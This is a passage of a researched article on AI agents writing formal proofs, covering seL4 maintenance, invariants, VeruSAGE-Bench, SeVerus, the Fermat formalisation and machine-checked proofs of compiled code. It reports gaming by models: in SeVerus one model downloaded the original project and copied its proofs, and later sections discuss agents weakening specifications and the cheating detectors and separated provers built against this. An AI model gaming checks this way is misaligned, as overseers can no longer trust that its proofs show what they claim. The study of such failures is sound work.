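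The maintainers' milestones reflect this. For 64-bit Arm, Proofcraft finished the correctness proof in 2024, integrity in 2025 and confidentiality in August 2026. It could not announce a complete proof that the kernel isolates applications from one another on that processor family until the confidentiality proof was done. The real-time version, which the seL4 project calls its largest new feature, took years to verify because it changed much of the kernel and its interface. Proofcraft now has to port that proof from RISC-V to 64-bit Arm.

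Finished proofs also need upkeep. *Proof Robustness in the seL4 Verification*, a presentation on the project's maintenance, lists the main reasons for changing them, which don't include bugs in the kernel code. Engineers may reorganise or optimise the code, or add a feature or support for a new processor. They may also want to prove a new property, speed up existing proofs or make them easier to read. A new version of Isabelle can require changes too.

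A single change in the seL4 project can affect many proofs. In July 2025, the maintainers added a capability for sending software-generated interrupts on Arm processors. *seL4-L4.verified/proof*, a copy of the proof directory, shows related updates on a single day to the access-control proofs, the information-flow proofs and several other groups. According to Logical Hacking's copy of the change log, renaming isBlocked to isStopped in the C code in 2020 required matching edits to the Haskell prototype and two sets of refinement proofs. The same log records that the maintainers also had to adjust proofs in 2019 after changes to the wp tactic and the machine-word library.

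New features can also require new security arguments. The information-flow proof used to assume that a fixed schedule, compiled into the kernel, divided processor time between isolated groups of applications. In June 2026, Proofcraft delivered a way to load different schedules while the system is running, along with the supporting proof. Developers can now give virtual machines longer time slices during startup and shorter ones afterwards.

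Benchmarks go out of date for the same reasons. Lin and colleagues extracted their theorems from a March 2024 version of seL4. About 8% of the theorems in the three evaluation sets were no longer valid by the time He and colleagues ran their tests.

None of the five success rates measures how well a system repairs old proofs or how easy its own proofs are to maintain. For example, the 29-step proof of hv_inv_ex unfolds the definition of a register-reading operation, so it may break if the maintainers change that operation. The one-line human proof uses a lemma about the operation instead, so they could repair the lemma once and leave the proofs that use it unchanged. A maintenance test could take a real change from the project's history and require a system to repair every proof the change broke, so that they all check again.

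## Lemmas and invariants that nobody has stated yet

In a new verification project, many of the lemmas that a benchmark would supply haven't been written yet. A retriever can return only existing statements, so even perfect premise selection can't find the missing ones. A large proof consists mostly of intermediate lemmas like these, and someone has to formulate them before they can be proved.

*Can LLM Aid in Solving Constraints with Inductive Definitions?* (2026) requires that a new statement be provable and that the target theorem follow with its help. A stronger statement makes the target easier to prove, but is itself harder to prove and may be false.

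### An invariant that needs strengthening

To prove an invariant by induction, an engineer shows that it holds at the start and that every operation preserves it. An invariant that passes both checks is called inductive. Some true invariants fail the second check because the proof may assume only that the invariant held before the operation, and that assumption can allow states the system never reaches.

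Suppose an invented kernel manages one object. Let n be the number of capabilities that point to it, and let c be a counter that the kernel uses to decide when to free the object's memory. Both start at 1. There are three operations:

- **Copy** duplicates an existing capability and adds 1 to both n and c.
- **Delete** removes a capability and subtracts 1 from both. If c reaches 0, the kernel frees the object.
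- **Overwrite** replaces a capability to this object with a capability to something else. This subtracts 1 from n, but the kernel leaves c alone.

The safety property P is that once the kernel has freed the object, n is 0, so no capability points to memory no longer in use. P is always true in this system, but it isn't inductive. P holds in a state where n = 2, c = 1 and the object is still in use. Delete then brings c to 0, and the kernel frees the object while one capability still points to it. The kernel can never reach that starting state, but P alone doesn't rule it out.

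The remedy is to prove a stronger invariant, a step called inductive strengthening. Adding the condition c ≥ n works, because if Delete brings c to 0, then n can't be larger than 0 either. The stronger condition c = n would also handle Delete, but it is false because Overwrite changes only n.

| Operation | P alone | P and c = n | P and c ≥ n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | preserved | preserved | preserved |
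| Delete | **not preserved** | preserved | preserved |
| Overwrite | preserved | **not preserved** | preserved |

Copy and Overwrite never free anything, so an engineer could prove that they preserve P without considering the counter. With the stronger invariant, both also need a proof that they preserve c ≥ n, as does every operation added later. Suppose a developer adds a fast copy operation that makes two copies but adds only 1 to c. It preserves P but breaks c ≥ n. Starting from n = c = 1, one fast copy and two deletes would free the object while a capability still points to it.

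For hardware designs, a solver can check candidate invariants automatically. In *Large Lemma Miners* (2025), language models propose lemmas, and a program searches for a set that is inductive together, since some lemmas aren't inductive on their own. In a kernel proof, each such check can be a theorem that takes an engineer days to prove.

### The invariants behind seL4

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report over 150 invariants across the levels of the specification. Some are routine, such as the requirement that objects don't overlap in memory. Most of the effort went into invariants specific to how seL4 works, including those that make it safe to reuse memory.

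Before seL4 reuses a region of memory, it has to be sure that nothing still refers to the old objects there. Searching the whole system would be slow. Instead, the kernel checks whether the capability for that region has any children in the derivation tree, its record of which capabilities derive from which. Klein and colleagues justify this shortcut with a chain of invariants, which in simplified form includes these three:

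1. If an object holds references to other objects, some capability points to it.
2. Any capability that points to an object in the region is a descendant of the region's capability.
3. If one object refers to another, the second has a reference that leads back to the first.

Suppose the region's capability has no children. By the second invariant, no capability points to any object in the region. By the first, those objects hold no references. By the third, nothing else refers to them, because they would then have to hold a reference back. The team had to come up with these invariants and then prove that every kernel operation, including deletion, preserves them. The lemma cap_swap_valid_objs proves this for one invariant and one operation.

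Invariants took up most of the work on the first refinement proof and made some later changes hard to verify. When the developers added a system call that runs a short sequence of existing calls, updating the proofs took less than a week. Adding reply capabilities was much harder. The kernel creates one when a thread receives a message and deletes it after a single use. The change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, or 17% of the original proof effort. Creating and deleting capabilities safely requires many preconditions, and the team now had to prove them in many new places. Some preconditions didn't hold in those places, so the team had to write special-case proofs or change existing invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

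### How VeruSAGE-Bench works

None of the seL4 benchmarks measures whether a model can come up with new lemmas and invariants. *VeruSAGE-Bench*, by Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, measures this for the Rust verifier Verus, where much of a proof writer's job is choosing lemmas and hints for the solver.

The benchmark has 849 tasks from eight verified systems. Each task is to prove one function or lemma. The systems include an operating system called Atmosphere, a page-table manager called NRKernel, a memory allocator and a key-value store. Another system, Anvil, verifies controllers for Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines.

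The team gathered everything a task depends on into a single file, so the agent doesn't have to search for definitions or premises. Verus can log all the code it uses to check a function, and a program turned that log into a standalone file that Verus can check. The average file has 954 lines, more than half of them specification. Each file includes the statements of any helper lemmas that the human proof used, but no proofs from the project.

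The team tested two kinds of agent. The first was a general coding agent with a short prompt, a copy of Verus and its standard library, and a program that detects cheating, such as weakening the specification. The second was built for Verus and has a planner that chooses among more than 16 specialised routines, such as those for induction or arithmetic. The agent stops after 20 steps or 20 minutes.

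| Model | General coding agent | Agent built for Verus |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5 (open model) | 25% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | not tested |

The specialised agent helped the weaker models, which made many syntax errors, but held back the stronger ones by forcing them to fix one error at a time. On one memory-allocator task, Sonnet 4.5 took ten steps to find a proof with the specialised agent and ran out of time. With the general agent, it wrote a 53-line change and finished in two and a half minutes.

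Feedback from Verus was still essential. Sonnet 4.5's first attempt was correct on only about 3% of tasks, so with one attempt per task it would have lost nearly all of its successes. An agent that knows it can try again may take less care the first time, but probably not enough to explain a gap between 3% and 81%.

Memorised proofs don't explain the high scores either. The team received Atmosphere's code in November 2025, before it was public, so neither Sonnet 4.5 nor Opus 4.5 could have seen it in training. Sonnet scored 83% on Atmosphere's 157 tasks and Opus scored 93%, almost the same as their scores on the whole benchmark.

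Atmosphere also had lemmas that its developers hadn't proved yet. Sonnet 4.5 completed a file with ten of them in 12 minutes, for $11, and found that five lemmas in the file needed different statements. One lemma was that if you remove the first element of a sequence, the rest doesn't contain that element. This is false for the sequence [1, 1], so the model added the condition that the sequence has no duplicates. The developers confirmed all five corrections.

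For another 17 functions, the developers had written much of the proof but left gaps. Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of these proofs when it could see the partial versions and only six when it started from scratch. With so few functions, the exact numbers don't mean much, but the developers' intermediate steps seem to have helped a lot.

### Removing the helper lemmas

The human proofs for 460 of the 849 tasks use helper lemmas. A second version of these tasks left out the lemmas, except any that were really axioms and so had no proof to find. The agent had to decide for itself how to break up the problem.

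Opus 4.5's success rate on the 460 tasks fell from 92% to 87%, and Sonnet 4.5's fell from 71% to 57%. The table lists the larger projects by average specification length across all their tasks. Two small projects appear only in the total, and both models proved all nine of their tasks.

| Project | Lines of specification | Tasks without lemmas | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5, cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
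| Anvil controllers | 2,037 | 58 | 19% | 41% | $96 |
| Atmosphere | 731 | 71 | 58% | 96% | $59 |
| NRKernel | 676 | 133 | 44% | 84% | $85 |
| Storage system | 249 | 29 | 55% | 93% | $28 |
| IronKV (key-value store) | 141 | 30 | 50% | 97% | $22 |
| Memory allocator | 51 | 47 | 72% | 100% | $24 |
| Anvil's logic library | 29 | 83 | 95% | 100% | $2 |
| All | 498 | 460 | 57% | 87% | $52 |

The published rates imply that Opus 4.5 proved about 23 fewer tasks without the lemmas, and the Anvil controllers can account for the whole drop. It proved at least 47 of the 58 controller tasks with the lemmas and 24 without them. On the other 402 tasks, it did about equally well either way, so it could evidently prove most of those functions without being given the lemmas.

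Sonnet 4.5 lost about 64 tasks, at most 12 of them from the controllers. It relied on the human lemmas in many projects, while the stronger model needed them mainly in the hardest one. Both models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of where the limit is now.

The controllers have by far the longest specifications, but length isn't the only difficulty. Atmosphere's specifications are slightly longer than NRKernel's, yet Opus 4.5 did better on Atmosphere. The human proofs for the controllers also depend on long chains of lemmas, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of a long specification from that of a long chain.

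Finding new lemmas was expensive even when it worked. The average cost of a controller task rose from $33 to $96 when the lemmas were removed, for nearly the same tasks. On one controller task, Opus 4.5 spent more than $500 and still failed. The team also compares the $52 average with $13.65 for normal tasks, but the lower figure covers all 849 tasks, including those whose human proofs need no lemmas, so the increase for the same tasks is probably less than fourfold.

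### Why the agents failed

The team examined every normal task that Sonnet 4.5 failed and found three recurring problems. In the storage system, the model didn't expand a macro that generates definitions. In NRKernel, many definitions are deliberately hidden, so a proof has to use lemmas about them. The model kept trying to see the definitions even though the lemmas were enough.

The third problem was finding inductive invariants for the Anvil controllers. People often proved a stronger invariant than the task required, because the required one wasn't inductive. Sonnet 4.5 didn't manage to do this. The team attributes Opus 4.5's failures on 17% of the normal controller tasks to the same problem. Those tasks include the statements of the human helper lemmas, so the difficulty remains even when some intermediate statements are available.

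*ExVerus* (2026) describes one such failure. A controller keeps two lists of jobs, one scheduled and one in progress. The task was to prove that once the record for a job in progress has no deletion date, it never gets one. Jobs move from the scheduled list to the in-progress list, so the proof also needs the invariant that scheduled jobs have no deletion date.

The general coding agent chose a suitable plan but left the key step for the solver to fill in. After 16 minutes, it concluded that the proof was impossible. A second run with the same prompt also failed. Another version of the prompt required the agent to write down a specific state in which the proof broke down. This led it to examine where a new job in progress comes from and to find that it needed the invariant about scheduled jobs. It then wrote an eight-line helper lemma that let it use this invariant at every point in time,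 and completed the proof.

This is one selected example, and the task already included the invariant as an assumption, so the agent only had to work out how to use it and invent the small lemma.

### Returning tasks to their repositories

Putting everything in one file removes another part of the work, so a VeruSAGE-Bench experiment ran Sonnet 4.5 on five tasks in their original projects. The model proved all three IronKV tasks, but took 1.6 times as long and cost 2.2 times as much as with single files. It proved only one of the two Atmosphere tasks, though it had solved both as single files. On the other, it reached its usage limit after an hour and more than $40.

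Five tasks are too few to estimate a success rate. A real project can also make a task easier, because it contains other proofs to imitate. The benchmark now includes a version with every task in its original repository.

### Removing a whole chain of lemmas

*SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models inside six Verus projects. The targets are functions and lemmas that nothing else in the project uses, including the projects' main theorems. Each target has a series of levels, and at the first, only one supporting lemma lacks a proof. Later levels remove more proofs, then the lemmas themselves, until the agent has to prove the target with none of its original supporting lemmas.

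In 11 attempts during an early run, GPT-6 Sol downloaded the original project and copied its proofs. The team discarded the run and cut off internet access.

They then tested ten targets from each project, with a limit of $5 per attempt. Running every level would have cost too much, so they searched for the highest level each model could usually solve and assumed it could also solve the easier ones.

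| Project | GPT-6 Sol: targets proved without any of the lemmas | Estimated share of levels solved reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Vest, IronKV and PMemLog | 30 of 30 | 100% |
| TLA-RS (distributed systems) | 8 of 10 | 67% |
| NRKernel | 5 of 10 | 22% |
| Anvil | 9 of 10 | 11% |
| All | 52 of 60 | 35% |

The two columns differ so much because a few targets have most of the levels. One Anvil theorem, which states that four controllers are safe and eventually settle into a stable state, has 894 of the 981 levels tested in that project. GPT-6 Sol reached only about level 23 on it, but proved the other nine Anvil targets with no lemmas. All eight targets it failed have at least 86 levels. The 52 successes therefore better show how it does on a typical target, and the 35% mostly reflects its trouble with the largest theorems.

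The budget may explain many of these failures. Of GPT-6 Sol's 107 failed attempts, 88 ended when it had spent $5, about a tenth of Opus 4.5's average cost on VeruSAGE-Bench tasks without lemmas. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model that could do much more work for the same money, solved 16 of the 44 levels on which GPT-6 Sol ran out of budget. But GPT-6 Luna still failed on 11 of the 60 targets without ever reaching the limit, often because it stopped early.

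Induction was a particular obstacle in TLA-RS. Its longest series includes a safety proof for Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data on several servers consistent. Levels 112 to 223 all require proofs of the same three inductive lemmas, and whenever GPT-6 Luna failed in that range, it failed on exactly those three. The levels include the lemmas' statements, so the hard part was proving them.

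When GPT-6 Sol succeeded, it rarely recreated the human lemmas. Silva and colleagues examined 200 solved levels with some lemmas removed and found that the model wrote entirely different lemmas in 53% and none in 32%. Only 15% of the solutions included any of the original statements. This is further evidence against memorisation, but it also means the agent had to invent fewer lemmas than were removed. Some human lemmas may be there for readability or reuse, and an agent can put the same reasoning directly into the main proof. GPT-6 Sol's proofs contained more repeated code than the human ones, which could make them harder to maintain.

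Both benchmarks still supply the target theorem and the definitions it uses. Silva and colleagues plan harder versions that also remove some definitions and the specifications of every function except the target. The VeruSAGE-Bench team has no evidence that current models can break a whole project's goal into suitable specifications for each function. In 2026, agents helped produce a 1.6-million-line Rocq proof about the xv6 operating-system kernel in 102 days. But people were heavily involved in designing its intermediate layers, abstractions and specifications, according to *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026).

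## Agents that work inside a whole project

An agent can open files, search the project, run the checker, read the result and change its plan, so it doesn't have to write a proof using only what was in its first prompt.

### One loop on an invented project

Suppose a small Isabelle project stores records as a list of pairs, each with a key and a value. Its first file defines two operations. `remove k s` deletes every pair with key k from the store s, and `put k v s` removes k and then adds the pair (k, v) at the front. Two more files contain lemmas. In a fourth, an agent has to prove that put never creates duplicate keys:

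unique s ⟹ unique (put k v s)

Here unique s means that no key occurs twice in s.

| Step | What the agent does | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the first file and reads the definitions | put uses remove, which the theorem doesn't mention |
| 2 | Unfolds put and unique, then simplifies | Two goals remain: k is not a key of remove k s, and remove k s has no duplicate keys |
| 3 | Searches for lemmas about remove | The second file has one: looking up k in remove k s finds nothing |
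| 4 | Searches for a link between failed lookups and missing keys | The third file has it, and the two lemmas together prove the first goal |
| 5 | Finds no lemma for the second goal, so it states one, unique s ⟹ unique (remove k s), and tries induction | One goal is left: a key that was not in the store is still absent after remove |
| 6 | Guesses that remove leaves the set of keys unchanged | QuickCheck finds a counterexample, the store [(1, 5)] with k = 1 |
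| 7 | Weakens the guess: every key of remove k s is also a key of s | Isabelle accepts this, then the lemma from step 5, then the theorem |

A model writing the script in a single pass would have had to predict the goals in steps 2 and 5. A retriever that searched once, using the theorem's statement, would have looked for put and unique but not remove. The lemmas in steps 5 and 7 didn't exist, so no retriever could have found them. More samples from the original prompt would have lacked the same information, whereas each round of the loop adds some and so changes the model's chance of success.

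The agent can also save its two lemmas with a note about when to use them. Suppose its next task concerns renaming a key, which removes the old key and then puts its value under the new one. The lemma from step 5 covers the removal and the theorem covers the insertion, so the new proof takes two steps.

The result still depends on the model's choices. Step 4 required using a lemma about lookups to help prove a goal about keys, and a weaker model might have unfolded every definition and got stuck. On VeruSAGE-Bench, the same general coding agent did far better with Claude Opus 4.5 than with GPT-5. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an intermediate stage, in which the coding agent Claude Code completed many complex proof steps by itself but needed a human "project manager" to guide the overall formalisation.

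### Keeping track of thousands of theorems

A model can keep track of everything that happens in a seven-step loop, but not in a project with thousands of theorems. This limitation hampered Anthropic's first attempts to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively.

The project succeeded after the team moved it to Prove2Me, a platform for collaborative formalisation designed by Tianyi Peng and others at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies, which the agents used to decide what to prove next. It stores statements and proofs in separate files, so Lean has less to recompile. It also keeps a plain-language description of each statement, much as KVerus does for lemmas in Verus, so that agents can find and reuse existing results.

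Dozens of agents then finished the proof in 11 days. They proved 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library they built on. Humans gave mathematical guidance only through occasional instructions about which result to prioritise.

Current agents can evidently handle deep chains of dependencies. But the failed attempts give some support to Ahn and colleagues' suspicion that better models alone may not be enough, since Anthropic credits much of the success to the way Prove2Me organised the work.

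Notes can also help one model continue another's work. *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) describes using Claude to formalise the main result of a recent financial mathematics paper in Isabelle. A tool called PIDE MCP gave Claude a live view of Isabelle, much like a human user's. Claude Fable 5 worked until it reached its usage limit, and Claude Opus 5 then continued from the current proof state, using Fable's notes and plans. After three weeks, the proof was complete and more than 100,000 lines long. Traytel mostly encouraged the models to keep going, but sometimes suggested that they check the Archive of Formal Proofs before formalising a new concept.

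In both cases, mathematicians had already written a proof. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents followed a published simplification of Andrew Wiles's argument, which supplied the overall plan and many of the intermediate results. The seL4 team had no written proof to follow when it worked out the kernel's invariants.

### Proving that programs don't crash

Software rarely comes with a written proof, but many libraries have tests. In October 2026, Anthropic and the startup Theorem used these tests to produce formal proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

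The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing, which runs software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point that passes an input to the library. The team automatically converted existing tests into formal specifications, which in simplified form state:

for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally

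Exiting normally means finishing without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so testing them all is impossible.

The same specification works for an image decoder and a text parser, and nobody has to describe what either program should do. The proofs still take work. To show that a loop never reads past the end of a buffer, for example, a proof needs an invariant that relates the loop's position to the buffer's length. Proofs about pointers need facts similar to seL4's valid_objs.

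The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq. The proof for a binary of 18,000 instructions is about 600,000 lines long, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

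A program can satisfy this specification and still be useless, like a parser that never crashes because it rejects every input. The functional proof of seL4 is much stronger because it shows that the C code does only what the abstract specification allows. The Anthropic project did go further in one case, proving that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format conforms to the published standard, RFC 1950, but few programs have a standard that precise.

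The no-crash proofs also apply only to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The programs use musl, a small version of the standard C library, whereas most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors with a larger version called glibc. Leip (2026) reports in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that before a plain C program reaches its own code, glibc on x86 tends to execute about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V. The string comparison function has 14 instructions and four branches in musl's RISC-V version, compared with 316 instructions and 45 jumps in the glibc version for Leip's test processor.

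The security company Zellic and its collaborator V12 began work in mid-September and by the end of October had published a proof covering complete runs of an x86 program with glibc. They combined frontier models with expert human guidance. The theorem assumes one specific processor, a kernel that never refuses certain memory requests, and no outside interference with the program. It also allows the program to crash during glibc's start-up, before the program's own code begins. Their framework doesn't yet handle multithreaded programs or programs that load glibc separately when they start, as most Linux programs do.

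### Signal's security properties

A Google DeepMind project proved properties closer to those of seL4. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified parts of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol behind the Signal messaging app. They worked on its unmodified code, compiled for 64-bit Arm processors.

When two people start a conversation, their devices use a procedure called PQXDH to agree on a shared secret. A second procedure, the Triple Ratchet, then keeps replacing the encryption keys. The proofs establish that the shared secret stays confidential and that each side can authenticate the other. They also cover forward secrecy, which protects past messages if someone steals the current keys, and post-compromise security, which lets a conversation become secure again after such a theft.

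In AlphaProof Code, a person guides one agent in writing the specification in Lean, and a formal definition describes what each processor instruction does. A team of prover agents then works on the proofs without human help. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification, so the provers can't weaken the theorem to make it easier to prove.

A no-crash proof has to show that the instructions never do anything forbidden. The Signal proofs also have to connect the instructions to the steps of a protocol, and the protocol to what an attacker could learn. The seL4 proofs are layered in a similar way. Chaudhuri and colleagues say the Signal proofs are the first to make such a connection for the unmodified code of a widely used implementation of a cryptographic protocol.

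However, EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proofs cover only a small test program that uses libsignal for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole library.

Chaudhuri and colleagues count about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, while the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million". According to the paper, the proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that people have to trust. That is one line for every 250 lines of proof, but three times the length of seL4's C code.

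### Inheriting other people's proofs

These results are strong evidence against the general claim that language models can't handle large verification projects. They are weaker evidence about how agents would perform on seL4, because the Anthropic and DeepMind agents wrote most of the proofs themselves, although other people had written the code.

An agent that builds its own library can choose definitions that suit its proofs. If a lemma turns out to be awkward, the agent can restate it and update whatever depends on it. It can also name things consistently and describe each result in a form it can search later.

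On seL4, an agent would have to work with choices that engineers made over many years. It would need to learn which lemmas are tagged for wp, which definitions to leave folded, and which names the maintainers have changed. It couldn't freely restate an invariant, because thousands of other proofs might use it. Testing an idea could also take much longer, especially in the slow proofs about C code.

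Traytel's reminders to check the Archive of Formal Proofs suggest that an agent may find it easier to redevelop a concept than to search for an existing version and learn how to use it. This wastes some effort in a new project, but in an inherited one it could leave the maintainers with two definitions of the same thing and no lemmas connecting them.

Agents have done well in smaller inherited projects, including the Lean repositories that Lwin used and most of the SeVerus targets. GPT-6 Sol failed to prove the largest SeVerus theorems, possibly because its budget was small.

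An agent could be tested directly on Proofcraft's remaining port of the real-time seL4 proof to 64-bit Arm. It would start with the existing specifications, invariants and RISC-V proof, and it would succeed only if every affected session built without skipped proofs. The maintainers could then judge whether they would keep its work.

### Cost, size and checking time

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each theorem in the final version. Both figures include the agents' reasoning and failed attempts. Smaller projects can need far fewer resources. In another Anthropic experiment, agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalise Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

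Agents also write very long proofs. The Fermat proof is ten times the length of all the seL4 proofs, and the no-crash proofs are about 140 times as long. A computer has to check these lines, and someone may later have to change them, even though nobody has to read them. The Fermat proof averages about 440 lines per theorem, and roughly 7% of its non-boilerplate lines came from the failed early attempts.

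A long proof is less of a problem for a mathematical theorem, whose statement won't change, than for software. A proof about a binary applies to one sequence of instructions. If a developer fixes a bug or updates the compiler, the instructions change and the old proof may no longer apply. The proof's length may not matter much if an agent can repair it cheaply overnight, but developers may stop updating the proofs if every release requires another expensive run.

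Checking time also limits how quickly an agent can learn from its mistakes. The tools that helped on these projects, such as Prove2Me's separate files and the cached proof states that He and colleagues built for seL4, reduce how much old work the proof assistant repeats. Without them, even a very capable model could spend most of the day waiting for proofs to be checked.

### Whether the specification is right

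Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the main difficulty shifts to deciding what to prove. A proof assistant can't check whether the definitions describe the real program, or whether the theorem expresses what people want from the program.

Models often get the first part wrong. When asked to describe how the database Etcd implements the Raft protocol, Claude produced essentially the specification from the original Raft paper, according to SysMoBench, a benchmark of system descriptions. That specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across the leading models tested, descriptions scored almost 100% for syntax but only about 46% for matching the real system.

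Working directly on compiled code avoids this mistake, because the theorem is about the program's actual instructions. Keles (2026) agrees in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that this is an improvement, but points out that people still have to trust the descriptions of the processor and of how Linux runs a program.

A theorem can also be true only because its assumptions are impossible. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from FaithformBench, which tests how faithfully models translate mathematics into Lean. The original text contains the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. One model made x a natural number in its translation. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof of the false conclusion.

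The same thing can happen in software verification. If a specification assumes that a buffer is both empty and full, an agent can prove that any function using it is safe. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken a theorem when it should be looking for a bug. AlphaProof Code separates the provers from the specification so that they can't do this, but the separation doesn't help if the approved specification was wrong.

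The Fermat project could check its main statement easily by using a program to confirm that it matched the version already in Mathlib. The no-crash proofs started from tests that developers were already using, and the zlib proof had a public standard. For most software, someone has to write the specification and persuade other people that it is correct.

Errors can also occur outside what the proof covers. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzz testing a verified implementation of zlib. The test found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that a compiled Lean program needs to run. The proof didn't cover the runtime, so it could be valid even though running the program was unsafe.

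Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties they proved and what they had to trust. Readers used to assume that projects such as seL4 and the CompCert compiler had proved something worthwhile, because the work was demanding and other researchers examined it closely. But agents can now produce proofs much faster than experts can review the specifications.

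On seL4, an agent proving an existing lemma would start with definitions that people have reviewed and used for years. Adding a new system call would be riskier, because the agent would have to extend the abstract specification. If it gave an application too much authority in the specification and wrote C code to match, the refinement proof would still succeed. The integrity proof might expose the mistake, but only if the agent hadn't also changed the policy that defines what each application may do.
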